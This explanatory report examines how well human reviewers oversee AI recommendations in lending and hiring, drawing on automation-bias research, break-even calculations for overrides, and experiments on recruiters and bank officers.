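# Human supervision of AI decisions on jobs, credit and military targets

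## What a human reviewer is supposed to add

Human oversight of AI means that a person reviews an AI system's output or operation and can change or stop its effect. Employers, lenders, public agencies and armed forces use AI to recommend who gets a job, a loan or a benefit, and which targets to bomb. They usually promise that a person looks at each recommendation before anyone acts on it, and the European Union has written a duty of human oversight into law. The promise is based on the assumption that the person will catch the machine's mistakes.

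For example, a woman might apply for a bank loan to replace a van. The bank's software compares her file with past loans and produces a risk score, which predicts how likely she is to default. Her income halved last spring, so her score is poor and the software recommends refusal. A loan officer sees the score and the file and has to accept or reject the recommendation. On the phone, the woman explains that she spent four months caring for her father and has since gone back to full-time work. The model has no field for this soft information, meaning facts about a case that are hard to put in a database.

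Software that recommends whether to grant a loan but leaves the formal decision to a person is a decision-support system. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use, and the loan officer is the reviewer. If the software recommends refusing a loan and the officer grants it, that is an override, a decision that departs from the AI's recommendation. Does the officer's involvement produce better decisions than the software would make alone? Has the bank given the officer the time, information, authority and incentive to do the job?

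### Approving, monitoring and setting the rules

The loan officer must approve each decision before the application can proceed. A fraud analyst at the same bank may instead watch card payments that software blocks or allows by itself, and step in when something looks wrong. The bank's credit committee decides which loans the software may score, where to set the cut-off and when to withdraw the model, but never sees an applicant. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, sort such arrangements into a human in the loop, on the loop and over the loop.

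Some errors show up only across many cases. If a model refuses women more often than men with the same repayment record, a loan officer can't tell from one file. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides oversight into layers. Real-time oversight halts or changes single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight uses totals collected over days or weeks and leads to retraining or redesign. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. One person can work in several layers. For example, a loan officer who overrides a score may also report that the model keeps misjudging seasonal workers.

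The phrase "human in the loop" leaves out most of what a reviewer is supposed to add. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites a typical definition, which requires only that human input remain in the process at some level, and calls it too vague to be useful. That definition covers both an officer who spends an hour on a file and one who clicks "accept" after three seconds.

### What the job requires

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz and colleagues argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) explains that such a person has the means to intervene, knows enough to recognise a risk, is in control of themselves (a tired or drunk reviewer is not) and wants to do the job properly. A loan officer therefore needs the ability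 to spot errors, the attention and will to look for them, and the authority and time to act.

The officer's ability depends partly on what they can see. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal-detection task, in which the signs of a bad recommendation must reach the reviewer, who must then notice them and interpret them correctly. Ability also depends on whether the officer knows anything the model does not. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses the case where a person and a model draw on the same evidence but the person treats the two opinions as independent. If the score already reflects a missed payment, an officer who marks the applicant down for it counts it twice. The phone call about the sick father does add information, because the model never had it.

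Reviewers can have the ability and authority to intervene but lack the will. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, gives an example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt system compared tax data with the incomes that welfare recipients had reported, and issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but performance targets rewarded the number issued, and many staff processed them without proper review.

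Reviewers in Poland lacked practical authority as well as time. From 2014 to 2019, public employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers were formally allowed to override the category. But according to the European Data Protection Supervisor, they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to step in, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Under these conditions, an adviser can notice an error and want to fix it but still leave it uncorrected.

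All of these failures produce rubber-stamping, in which reviewers approve recommendations without examining them. An outsider cannot tell from a log of approvals which condition was missing.

### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and loss of skill

Researchers studied people who supervise machines, mainly in control rooms and cockpits, long before banks had machine learning. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described industrial plant operators whose work had shrunk to watching an automatic controller and taking over when it failed. Taking over demands more skill than routine operation because something has usually gone wrong by then. But skill fades without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent a long time watching may have become an inexperienced one. Bainbridge also worried that the next generation of operators would never have learned to run the process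 by hand. Similarly, a recruit who has only ever seen risk scores may lack the knowledge that a loan officer with ten years of interviewing borrowers brings to them.

Attention is the other weak point. Bainbridge cited experiments on vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not keep an effective watch, for more than about half an hour, on a display where very little happened. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also called it "an impossible task" for operators to judge whether a controller's decisions are acceptable when the controller was installed because it decides better than they do. This argument is strongest where operator and computer work from the same readings and clear rules fix the right decision, and weaker for an officer who has just spoken to the applicant.

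Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured the effect of an automated aid in an experiment published in 1999. Eighty students flew a simple flight simulator. Half had a computer aid that announced events and gave instructions, and half had only their instruments. The experimenters told the aided students that the instruments were always right and that the aid sometimes was not. Skitka gives the counts in *Automation*, a report to NASA on what is evidently the same experiment. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although their instruments contradicted each one. Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported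 that students missed 41% of the unannounced events with the aid and 3% without it, and that aided students followed 65% of the wrong instructions.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output more than its reliability warrants and to discount contrary evidence. It can lead a reviewer to miss a problem because the system did not flag it, which is an error of omission, or to act on wrong advice from the system, which is an error of commission. A loan officer who overlooks a forged payslip because no warning appeared makes an error of omission, and one who refuses a sound applicant because of the score makes an error of commission.

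The students underrated the computer. Skitka found that they thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. A wish to save effort therefore explains their behaviour better than too much trust does. They also did better overall than the students without help, with 88.67 correct responses per 100 events against 83.68, because the aid was right so often. This weakness is not limited to novices. Aviation Today described simulated flights in which a cockpit display falsely announced an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, then wrote in a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

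In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish a weak form of automation bias, in which people do not consult easily available contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they see the evidence and follow the machine anyway. Requiring a reviewer to open the file helps only against the weak form. They do not count it as automation bias when an unreasonable workload leaves an operator no chance to verify anything, and in that case they place the fault in how the organisation uses the system.

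People also err in the opposite direction, rejecting automated advice that is better than their own judgment. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this tendency in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). They found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Many chose the human even after watching the algorithm do better.

More recent data show that people often reject good advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) covers ten datasets in which the AI was right 77% of the time. In 21% of all cases, the AI was right and the person had first chosen a different answer. People switched in only 34% of those cases, so they kept a wrong answer in roughly 14% of all cases. Attachment to their first answer may explain this just as well as a dislike of algorithms. The same habit protected them when the AI was wrong, because they rejected 80% of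 the incorrect advice that contradicted them.

The same reviewer can have both problems. A loan officer may accept scores without question for months, then start overruling good ones after one leads to an embarrassing default.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" became prominent in the debate over autonomous weapons as a way to distinguish real control from merely signing off. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out two conditions for it, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons, so if a hospital next to a target is a reason to hold fire, its presence has to change what the system does. Tracing requires that an outcome lead back to at least one person who understood the system and can answer for the result. A loan officer who signs the refusal letter but has never learned what goes into the score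 does not meet the tracing condition, though the head of credit who chose the model might. Having a person approve every case is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for tracing.

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents and found seven that called for "meaningful" human input, but none defined it precisely. Together, the seven suggested that reviewers must be free to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information themselves. Green doubts that the freedom to disagree helps, because in most of the research he reviews, people override algorithms at the wrong times.

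### When review raises accuracy

How good do overrides have to be? Take yes-or-no decisions that each have a right answer. The AI is right with probability $a$. The reviewer corrects a share $c$ of its errors and overturns a share $f$ of its correct answers. With only two possible answers, overriding a wrong one always gives the right one, and overriding a right one always gives a wrong one. The accuracy of the final decisions is therefore

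$$a + (1-a)c - af$$

and review raises accuracy only if

$$(1-a)c > af.$$

Suppose an AI assesses 1,000 loan applications and gets 900 right and 100 wrong. An officer who corrects 40% of the errors fixes 40 decisions. If the same officer also overturns 3% of the correct recommendations, that makes 27 decisions wrong, and the bank ends up with 13 more correct decisions than the AI would have made alone. At 5%, the officer makes 45 decisions wrong, and the bank ends up with 5 fewer correct decisions than with the AI alone. The officer breaks even when overturning 40 of the 900 correct recommendations, or about 4.4%.

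| Reviewer of 1,000 cases, AI right on 900 | Errors corrected | Correct answers overturned | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrects 40% of errors, overturns 3% of correct answers | 40 | 27 | +13 |
| Corrects 40% of errors, overturns 5% of correct answers | 40 | 45 | −5 |
| Overrides 5% of cases at random | 5 | 45 | −40 |

A reviewer can wrongly overturn only a small share of the AI's correct recommendations before adding more errors than they remove, because correct recommendations are so much more common than errors. That share shrinks as the AI improves. An AI that is right 99% of the time makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases. A reviewer who catches 40% of those errors would break even by wrongly overturning 4 of the 990 correct recommendations, or about 0.4%.

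For yes-or-no decisions, the rule is equivalent to saying that more than half of the overrides must be right. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) applies the same calculation to a method that overrules a majority vote without human reviewers. The change in accuracy is the number of wrong answers the method corrects minus the number of right answers it makes wrong, divided by the number of cases. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove a version for people and AI in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* They assume that the AI is more accurate than the person and that any answer both agree on stands. The combination then beats both the person and the AI if and only if the person's overrides are right more often than wrong. This partly answers Bainbridge, because a reviewer who is worse than the machine on average can still improve its decisions by disagreeing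 in the right cases.

Picking out the AI's errors is hard, even for specialists. Campagner and colleagues published counts from seven clinical studies in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's opinion and then made a final decision. From those counts one can calculate the share of the AI's errors that doctors corrected ($c$) and the share of its correct answers that they overturned ($f$). Radiologists reading knee scans worked with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. They corrected 66% of its errors but overturned 20% of its correct answers, so their final decisions were right 77% of the time, less often than the AI alone. Endoscopists judging bowel lesions corrected only 42% of their AI tool's errors but overturned just 5.5% of its correct answers, and accuracy rose from the tool's 73% to 80%.

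In three of the seven studies, doctors and AI together did better than either alone. In the other four, the AI alone was more accurate than the doctors alone, and most of the doctors' overrides were wrong. *Humanwashing* reports that Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reviewed more than a hundred studies. Combinations of people and AI did significantly worse than whichever of the two was better alone, though there were gains where the AI did not outperform the people.

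Both $c$ and $f$ vary with a reviewer's working conditions. An officer with two minutes per file will catch fewer errors than the same officer with twenty, and one whose manager discourages overrides will have a low $c$ and a low $f$. Experiments that try to improve reviewers' performance have to raise $c$ without also raising $f$.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

Accuracy counts every mistake as equal, and lenders do not. A borrower who defaults may cost the bank most of the loan, while refusing a good customer costs it the interest it would have earned. Let $K$ be the cost of the mistake that a correct override removes and $k$ the cost of the mistake that a wrong override creates. Review then pays if

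$$(1-a)cK > afk.$$

Suppose a default costs the bank five times as much as losing a good customer, and the officer described earlier corrects 40% of the AI's errors and overturns 5% of its correct answers. If the AI recommends approving 1,000 applicants, 100 of whom would default, the officer stops 40 bad loans and turns away 45 good customers. If losing a good customer costs one unit, the officer saves the bank 200 units and costs it 45, a net gain of 155, although accuracy falls from 90% to 89.5%.

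The result reverses when the officer reviews refusals instead of approvals. If the AI has recommended refusing 1,000 applicants, of whom 100 would have repaid, the officer approves 40 of those 100, worth 40 units, but also approves 45 applicants who default, at a cost of 225 units. To break even, the officer needs to be right in one of every six overrides that block an approval but five of every six that reverse a refusal, a difference that a single override rate for the whole bank would hide.

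The ratio also depends on whose losses are included. The woman with the van loses her livelihood if the bank wrongly refuses her, but that loss doesn't appear in the bank's accounts. A bank and a consumer advocate could agree on every number in the worked example and still disagree about whether the officer does any good.

### Outcomes nobody sees

Applying the rule requires knowing which recommendations were right, and a bank often never finds out, because it can't observe whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. If a loan officer approves someone the system recommended refusing, the bank can judge that override a year or two later by whether the borrower defaulted, but if the officer refuses someone the system recommended approving, the bank has no outcome to check. Courts have the same difficulty with scores that predict reoffending. A judge who releases a defendant scored as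 high risk may later see a new arrest, but a judge who detains a defendant never learns what that person would have done if free.

A bank sees the defaults on loans that an officer approved against the AI's advice, but it can't see which of the applicants the officer turned down against its advice would have repaid. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Only the mistaken approvals show up on the officer's record, so an officer who worries about that record has a reason to refuse.

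The problem also affects $a$, because the bank can measure its model only on the loans it made. Repayment by applicants whom officers approved as exceptions is weak evidence about others with the same score, because something about those applicants, perhaps a convincing phone call, persuaded an officer. A lender can approve a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse and see who repays, though this costs money, but a court can hardly release defendants at random. Researchers sometimes compare strict and lenient officers who receive similar cases, but that works only where cases are assigned almost at random.

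In the clinical studies, experts can establish afterwards whether a scan shows a torn ligament, whatever the doctor decided. Gaube and colleagues list feedback on past outcomes among the things that help reviewers interpret warning signs, but a loan officer who refuses a good borrower never finds out that the applicant would have repaid the loan.

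## Hiring: how reviewers use AI recommendations on job applicants

Like lenders, employers almost never learn how the applicants they rejected would have performed, so they can't tell from their own records whether recruiters improve on an AI's advice. Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing the applicants themselves. One experiment gave reviewers equally qualified candidates, so differences in merit could not explain a consistent preference for one race. Another used applicants whose test scores the experimenter already had.

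Kyra Wilson of the University of Washington cites a survey in which 80% of organisations that use AI hiring tools said they do not reject applicants without human review.

### Equally qualified candidates and biased advice

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the United States to screen résumés for 16 occupations. Eight were high-paying, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager, and eight were low-paying, such as housekeeper and usher. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Of the four qualified candidates, two were White and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate was unqualified and was included to check that participants were attentive. All the candidates were men, and their names and club memberships signalled their race. For each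 job, the researchers used the four work histories that other volunteers had given the most similar ratings beforehand.

Each participant screened candidates four times, first without AI and then with recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased, in random order. None of these recommendations came from a real model. The neutral AI recommended one White candidate and one of another race, while the severely biased AI recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other. To set the moderate level, the researchers ran a screening simulation on three real language models and copied the rate at which they favoured White candidates, which was about 74% for the well-paid jobs. Some participants saw the same degree of bias against White candidates.

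The researchers discarded any round in which a participant picked the unqualified man. Every remaining shortlist had three of the four qualified candidates, so two were of one race and one was of the other. The table gives the estimated share of shortlists with a White majority.

| AI's recommendations | Well-paid jobs | Badly paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
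| Moderately favour White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favour non-White candidates | 25% | 23% |
| White candidates only | 90% | 85% |
| Non-White candidates only | 9% | 14% |

Without AI, or with neutral advice, people chose White and non-White candidates at about equal rates; the gap between 41% and 54% could be due to chance. Under moderate bias, their choices closely matched the AI's, with no significant difference between the two. Under severe bias, they followed the AI slightly less closely. A shortlist can only have a White majority if it includes both White candidates, so people accepted both of the AI's picks 90% of the time.

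It is less clear that any one of these reviewers made a mistake. The four candidates were equally good, so a reviewer who used the AI to break a tie did not choose a worse candidate. The break-even rule for overrides cannot be applied here, because no shortlist of qualified candidates was wrong. The harm appears only when hundreds of reviewers break their ties in the same direction.

That defence is weaker for severe bias, which participants could see on a single screen when the AI recommended both White men and neither Black man. Most participants still followed the AI's recommendations, although Wilson told the University of Washington that people accepted its biases "unless bias is obvious".

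Distrusting the AI protected people from its bias only in some cases. When the AI recommended only non-White candidates for well-paid jobs, people who rated its advice as poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates than they were without AI. Among people who called the advice unimportant, severe bias that matched common stereotypes about race and status shifted choices by only 4% on average, while equally severe bias against those stereotypes shifted them by 49%. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people recognise familiar prejudice more easily than unfamiliar kinds that a model might develop.

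Half the participants took an implicit association test before screening candidates, and half took it afterwards. The test measures how fast a person sorts words and pictures into paired categories, here race and social status. Faster sorting is meant to indicate a stronger mental link. Employers already use such tests in training on unconscious bias. People who took it first favoured Black and Hispanic candidates for well-paid jobs about 13% more often. The University of Washington publicised this as a 13% drop in bias, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant, and people's scores on the test didn't help predict their choices. The order of the tasks did interact significantly with the status of the job, but that result doesn't concern the AI's advice, so it doesn't establish that the test helps anyone resist a biased recommendation.

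The participants came from Prolific, an online survey platform, and received a flat $8.65 for about 25 minutes. They were not professional recruiters and had no stake in whom they chose. Hiring experience made no detectable difference to their decisions, though the largest group of them reported having only a little. (The European Commission's experiment, with 1,411 people, did use professional reviewers.) The researchers discarded about a third of the 2,300 rounds, leaving 1,526. They dropped some because participants picked the unqualified candidate and others because of an error in how often the AI recommended each group.

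Field data from Denmark suggest the opposite. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 vacancies that recruiters handled at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, an AI listed 100 candidates, and the recruiter could work through the list or skip it and search the database. Kaya and Bogers divided the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the corresponding share for men, so 1 means parity. The ratio would have been 0.70 if recruiters had contacted the AI's top candidates. It was 0.81 for recruiters who skipped the list and 0.85 for those who used it before searching for more people.

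Recruiters therefore reduced the AI's tilt towards men, whereas Wilson's participants copied the AI's tilt on race. Differences in the work may explain this. Jobindex hides names, photos and gender from its recruiters. They look at about 106 CVs per vacancy and contact about 23 people, so a list of 100 leaves most of the choosing to them. But the recruiters decided when to use the AI, often according to how hard the vacancy looked, so the jobs in the two groups may have differed from the start. The ratio also compares recruiters' choices with everyone in the database, whether or not they suited the job. It measures balance between men and women and doesn't show whether recruiters picked better candidates.

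### Does better AI make recruiters worse?

Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that a more accurate AI can make human supervision harder, because people stop checking a machine that is usually right.

His model works as follows. A candidate is either suitable or not. The AI gives a signal $s$ between 0 and 1, and the recruiter uses it to work out the probability $P$ that the candidate is suitable. The recruiter can then take the AI's word for it, or study the application at a cost in effort of $C$. In the model, studying the application always reveals the truth. If a correct decision is worth 1, studying is worth $1 - C$, while taking the AI's word is worth $P$ or $1 - P$, whichever is larger. The recruiter therefore studies the application only when

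$$C \le P \le 1 - C.$$

If half of all candidates are suitable, then

$$P = \frac{s^{m-1}}{s^{m-1} + (1-s)^{m-1}},$$

where $m$ is the AI's precision. At $m = 1$ the signal is pure noise and $P$ is always one half. As $m$ rises, $P$ moves towards 0 or 1, and fewer candidates fall in the uncertain range where effort pays. Take a signal of 0.7 and a cost of 0.2. With $m = 2$, $P$ is 0.7, so the recruiter reads the application and gets it right. With $m = 3$, the same signal gives a $P$ of about 0.84. That is enough for the recruiter to stop reading, and about 16% of those decisions will be wrong.

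With the same cost of 0.2, the model gives these results over all candidates:

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Share of cases where the recruiter takes the AI's word | Final decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 65% | 10% | 1.4% |
| 75% | 40% | 4.0% |
| 94% | 88% | 2.2% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

When the AI improves from 65% to 75%, the number of wrong decisions nearly triples. Errors fall again only once the AI is good enough to make up for recruiters reading fewer applications. Algorithm aversion helps in this model because a recruiter who underrates the AI reads more applications.

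All of this depends on the assumption that a recruiter who makes the effort is always right. Dell'Acqua calls this a simplification and expects the tension to remain without it. But if a careful recruiter is still wrong more often than the AI, extra effort spent overruling the AI can make decisions worse, and the employer may be better off with an inattentive recruiter. The argument therefore depends on how good recruiters are by themselves.

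Dell'Acqua tested how recruiters use recommendations from AIs of differing accuracy. He hired 181 freelance recruiters at their usual rates, which averaged about $40 an hour, and offered a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview, judging only mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that includes a maths test, so he knew the right answer for each one. He randomly gave recruiters no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or one that always gave the right answer. He told those with an AI how accurate it was. The recruiters practised on the first 12 applications, with feedback, and Dell'Acqua analysed their decisions on the other 32.

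The recruiters gave less attention to applications when the stronger AI advised them, spending about 19 seconds on each, compared with 30 seconds with the weaker AI and 20 with no AI. They followed the stronger AI's recommendation about 74% of the time and the weaker AI's about 53%.

The popular account of the experiment goes further. Mollick's *Why great AI produces lazy humans*, an extract from a well-known book on working with AI, says that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI "or no AI at all". *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a look back at the study by Harvard Business School's AI institute, repeats only the comparison with low-quality AI and describes the results as clear.

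Jason Collins (2024) read the results table differently in *Human-AI collaboration*. His figures match those in Dell'Acqua's paper, which also includes the result for the perfect AI.

| Recruiters' AI | AI alone | Recruiters' decisions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | – |
| Weaker | about 75% | 75.4% | about 0 |
| Stronger | about 85% | 74.4% | about −11 points |
| Perfect | 100% | 84.8% | about −15 points |

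Recruiters with the stronger AI were right slightly more often than recruiters with no AI, so the table contradicts Mollick's comparison with "no AI at all". They were right one percentage point less often than recruiters with the weaker AI, but if the two AIs had the same effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. A second measure, which combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it on a ten-point scale, gives Dell'Acqua's case more support. Recruiters with the weaker AI scored about 7.4 and those with the stronger AI about 7.2, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

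Collins was more interested in how the recruiters compared with the AI alone. Out of 1,000 applications, the stronger AI would have got about 850 right, and the recruiters who used it got 744 right, so their overrides introduced 106 more errors than they corrected. Under the break-even rule, a recruiter who corrected all 150 of the AI's errors would still do worse than the AI alone if they also overturned more than 150 of its 850 correct recommendations, or about 18%. If the recruiters disagreed with the AI in 26% of cases, as the paper's figures suggest, only about three in ten of their overrides were right.

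That last figure is rough. The same calculation for the weaker AI implies that recruiters caught about 95% of its errors, which is hard to believe when they were right 72% of the time on their own. The net loss of 106 doesn't depend on that figure.

The recruiters with the perfect AI are a clearer example of Collins's point. They were told that it was right more than 99% of the time, but they still overruled it in about 15% of cases, and were wrong every time they did. More experienced recruiters gained less from the perfect AI than less experienced ones, which Dell'Acqua attributes to their habit of thinking for themselves.

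"Falling asleep at the wheel" describes how little time the recruiters spent, but their mistake was overruling the AI. With the stronger AI, they spent 19 seconds on an application and overruled its recommendation in about a quarter of cases. They would have scored 85% if they had accepted every recommendation. Collins concludes that employers should take recruiters out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

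He is right about this task, but the recruiters had to guess each applicant's maths score from only a few facts, with no chance to ask questions. The stronger AI was the best of the algorithms that about 400 software engineers had built to predict that score from the same survey. Employers rarely have anything like it, because they have no objective score for most of the qualities they want, and a model that learns from their past hiring decisions also learns the errors in them. A recruiter who interviews applicants may also pick up soft information that no model has.

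Collins doubts that the difference between the two AIs would replicate, though he is more hopeful about the difference in time spent. Besides giving different percentages, the instructions said that the stronger AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". If this wording made recruiters relax, an employer might keep them alert by describing a good AI more modestly rather than buying a worse one.

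### Influence before the point of review

In both experiments, the reviewer received a finished file with an AI recommendation beside it. In an ordinary recruitment team, AI may also have helped write the job description, the interview questions and the file itself.

Surati, Bellini and Black interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States between September and December 2025 for *Resume-ing Control* (2026). All used generative AI, mostly general tools such as ChatGPT and Gemini alongside recruiting software. Almost all felt that hiring decisions were theirs. One director of recruitment said that his team did not use AI for any "real decisions in hiring". He also explained that Gemini transcribed his team's conversations with the hiring manager and sorted them into themes. It then produced the interview questions and the rubric for scoring candidates, which left his team with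 little to do after that.

Other recruiters described the same division of labour. Surati and colleagues call the AI an "invisible architect" of the hiring decision. One recruiter let an AI agent screen résumés and moved the 15% it approved to interview "almost blindly", but still felt in control because the agent did only what she told it to do. Another saw no need to double-check the applicants her filter removed. A third pasted AI summaries of his interviews into the file for the hiring manager and said that people very rarely went back to the transcripts.

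A check at the end can't undo most of this. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, 100 of them would do it well, and the AI forwards 150 applicants to a recruiter, including 70 of the good ones. A recruiter with perfect judgment can find those 70, but not the other 30, because the recruiter never sees their applications. In terms of the break-even rule, the recruiter corrects none of the AI's wrongful rejections, however long they spend on the files they receive.

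A bad criterion is even harder to catch. Suppose an AI-written rubric for a warehouse supervisor awards points for experience with software that the warehouse doesn't use. A recruiter who applies the rubric faithfully will put the wrong person first. Because the mistake is in the rubric itself, the ranking will still be consistent with the scores and the interview notes, and the recruiter will have no reason to override it.

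A recruitment director's team used an AI-generated rubric without reviewing it. Nobody noticed that the seventh item did not belong there, and the team ranked candidates inappropriately as a result. The team then asked the director whether they should have asked the candidates about that item.

AI-written summaries carry a similar risk. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four language models write nearly a million summaries of invented résumés, changing only the applicant's name. Three sentences of each summary reported facts, and a fourth judged how well the applicant fitted the job. The facts stayed largely the same whatever the name. The wording of the judgment usually shifted only slightly, and the rare larger shifts were more common in the open-source models. When an AI then made hiring judgments from the summaries, the shifts made its decisions less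 stable without consistently hurting one group, so an audit that compares group averages might miss the problem. The experiment doesn't show how much the shifts would sway a human recruiter, but a recruiter who reads only one summary of an applicant can't tell whether a different name would have led to a more favorable one.

Early influence can also improve hiring. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reports a field experiment by Jabarian and Henkel that compared AI and human interviews across 53,660 applications, with human recruiters making the hiring decisions. The AI interviews led to more job offers, more people starting work and more of them staying through the first months. In two experiments in *Better Together* (2025), finalists chosen through AI interviews passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than those chosen through résumé screening.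 The gain may be largest in early-career technical jobs, where résumés provide little information. In these cases, AI gave the human decision-makers something they would otherwise have lacked, much as the phone call did for the loan officer.

The recruiters Surati and colleagues interviewed were less enthusiastic about results. One thought AI saved 60% of the working day, but another said nobody's placements had "gone through the roof". Several complained of receiving large numbers of applications written with AI, many from unsuitable candidates. They were now suspicious of résumés that matched the advertisement perfectly. Some had gone back to relying on gut instinct and "vibe checks" of whether a person would fit in, which can bring back the prejudices they hoped AI would remove.

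Many recruiters also felt they had little choice about using the tools. One senior recruiter's company had made greater use of AI a goal for every department, and another said their company was asking for it. A director of recruitment believed that firms without AI were "gonna die". Recruiters also saw colleagues fill vacancies faster with AI. These pressures affect review as well as adoption, because checking each output uses up some of the time that recruiters adopted AI to save.

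The other worry was loss of skill. One interviewee no longer wanted to read résumés by hand. Another used AI to write screening questions about technologies she did not understand, though she knew proper training would have taught her more. She compared herself to someone reading from a prompter. Some people did learn new skills from AI. One recruiter learned to write spreadsheet formulas by asking ChatGPT why hers failed. The most severe cases of skill loss were among junior staff. A recruiter with one year's experience was trying to rely less on ChatGPT because she did not want to end up unable to do her job without it.

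This is close to what Bainbridge feared for plant operators who had never run the process by hand, but 22 interviews can't establish how common it is. Surati and colleagues approached 560 people who had reported using generative AI in hiring, and fewer than 4% took part. The researchers relied on what recruiters remembered and were willing to say, and did not watch them work or test their skills. The interviews are better evidence of how the work is organised. Recruiters described handing rubrics, filters and summaries over to AI, often while insisting that it decided nothing.

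## Hiring and lending: the European Commission's test of professional reviewers

*On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021) points out that tests of an algorithm's fairness usually assume the organisation acts directly on its predictions. When a person makes the final decision, their preferences also affect who gets the job or loan. The EU's AI Act relies on human oversight to reduce the risk of discrimination, but a biased reviewer can also override a fair recommendation.

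The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, looked for both effects in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between applicants, with or without advice from an AI. They preregistered the experiment by publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance.

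### Applicants, models and reviewers

In February 2023, 528 members of the public acted as job and loan applicants. They had five minutes to add up as many sets of four small numbers as they could, and got 61 right on average. This score stood in for performance at work. They then played a trust game. If a banker lent them 100 points, worth €4.30, the loan would grow to 300 points, and they had to decide how many to give back. They could keep everything, but on average they returned 108. The amount they returned stood in for reliability as a borrower. Applicants earned money from these tasks only if a reviewer later chose them.

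Gaudeul and colleagues used the results to train two models for hiring and two for lending. All four used the applicant's age, education, income and "interview score", which came from a questionnaire about the applicant's experience of doing the sums. For each purpose, a "generic" model also used gender and nationality, while a "fair" model left them out. The researchers had first tried to correct for bias statistically, but could not get satisfactory results for gender and nationality at the same time.

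That summer, each reviewer chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. In most pairs, the applicants differed in either gender or nationality. Each reviewer's pay depended on one of the applicants they chose. Human-resources reviewers earned 4 points for every sum that applicant had got right, minus a wage of 100 points, and bankers earned whatever the borrower had repaid.

The researchers assigned 460 reviewers to work without AI, 474 to the fair AI and 477 to the generic one. Those with an AI saw an overall grade for each applicant, from double minus to double plus, and a similar grade for each characteristic. A man might get a plus for his gender and a minus for his age. The grades for characteristics came from LIME, a method that estimates how much each piece of information moved the model towards yes or no in a particular case.

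The researchers also warned reviewers with the generic AI that its grades took gender and nationality into account, so relying on it might lead them to discriminate. A table showed that it gave high importance to being male and low importance to being German. Reviewers with the fair AI were told that it minimised the influence of both characteristics. The researchers asked comprehension questions, and about a third of the professionals who started the survey went no further because of their answers.

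### How much the advice counted

When the AI graded one applicant two levels above the other, the strongest recommendation it could give, reviewers chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues had predicted that reviewers would follow the fair AI more often than the generic one, but they found no difference, and reviewers didn't rate the fair AI as fairer.

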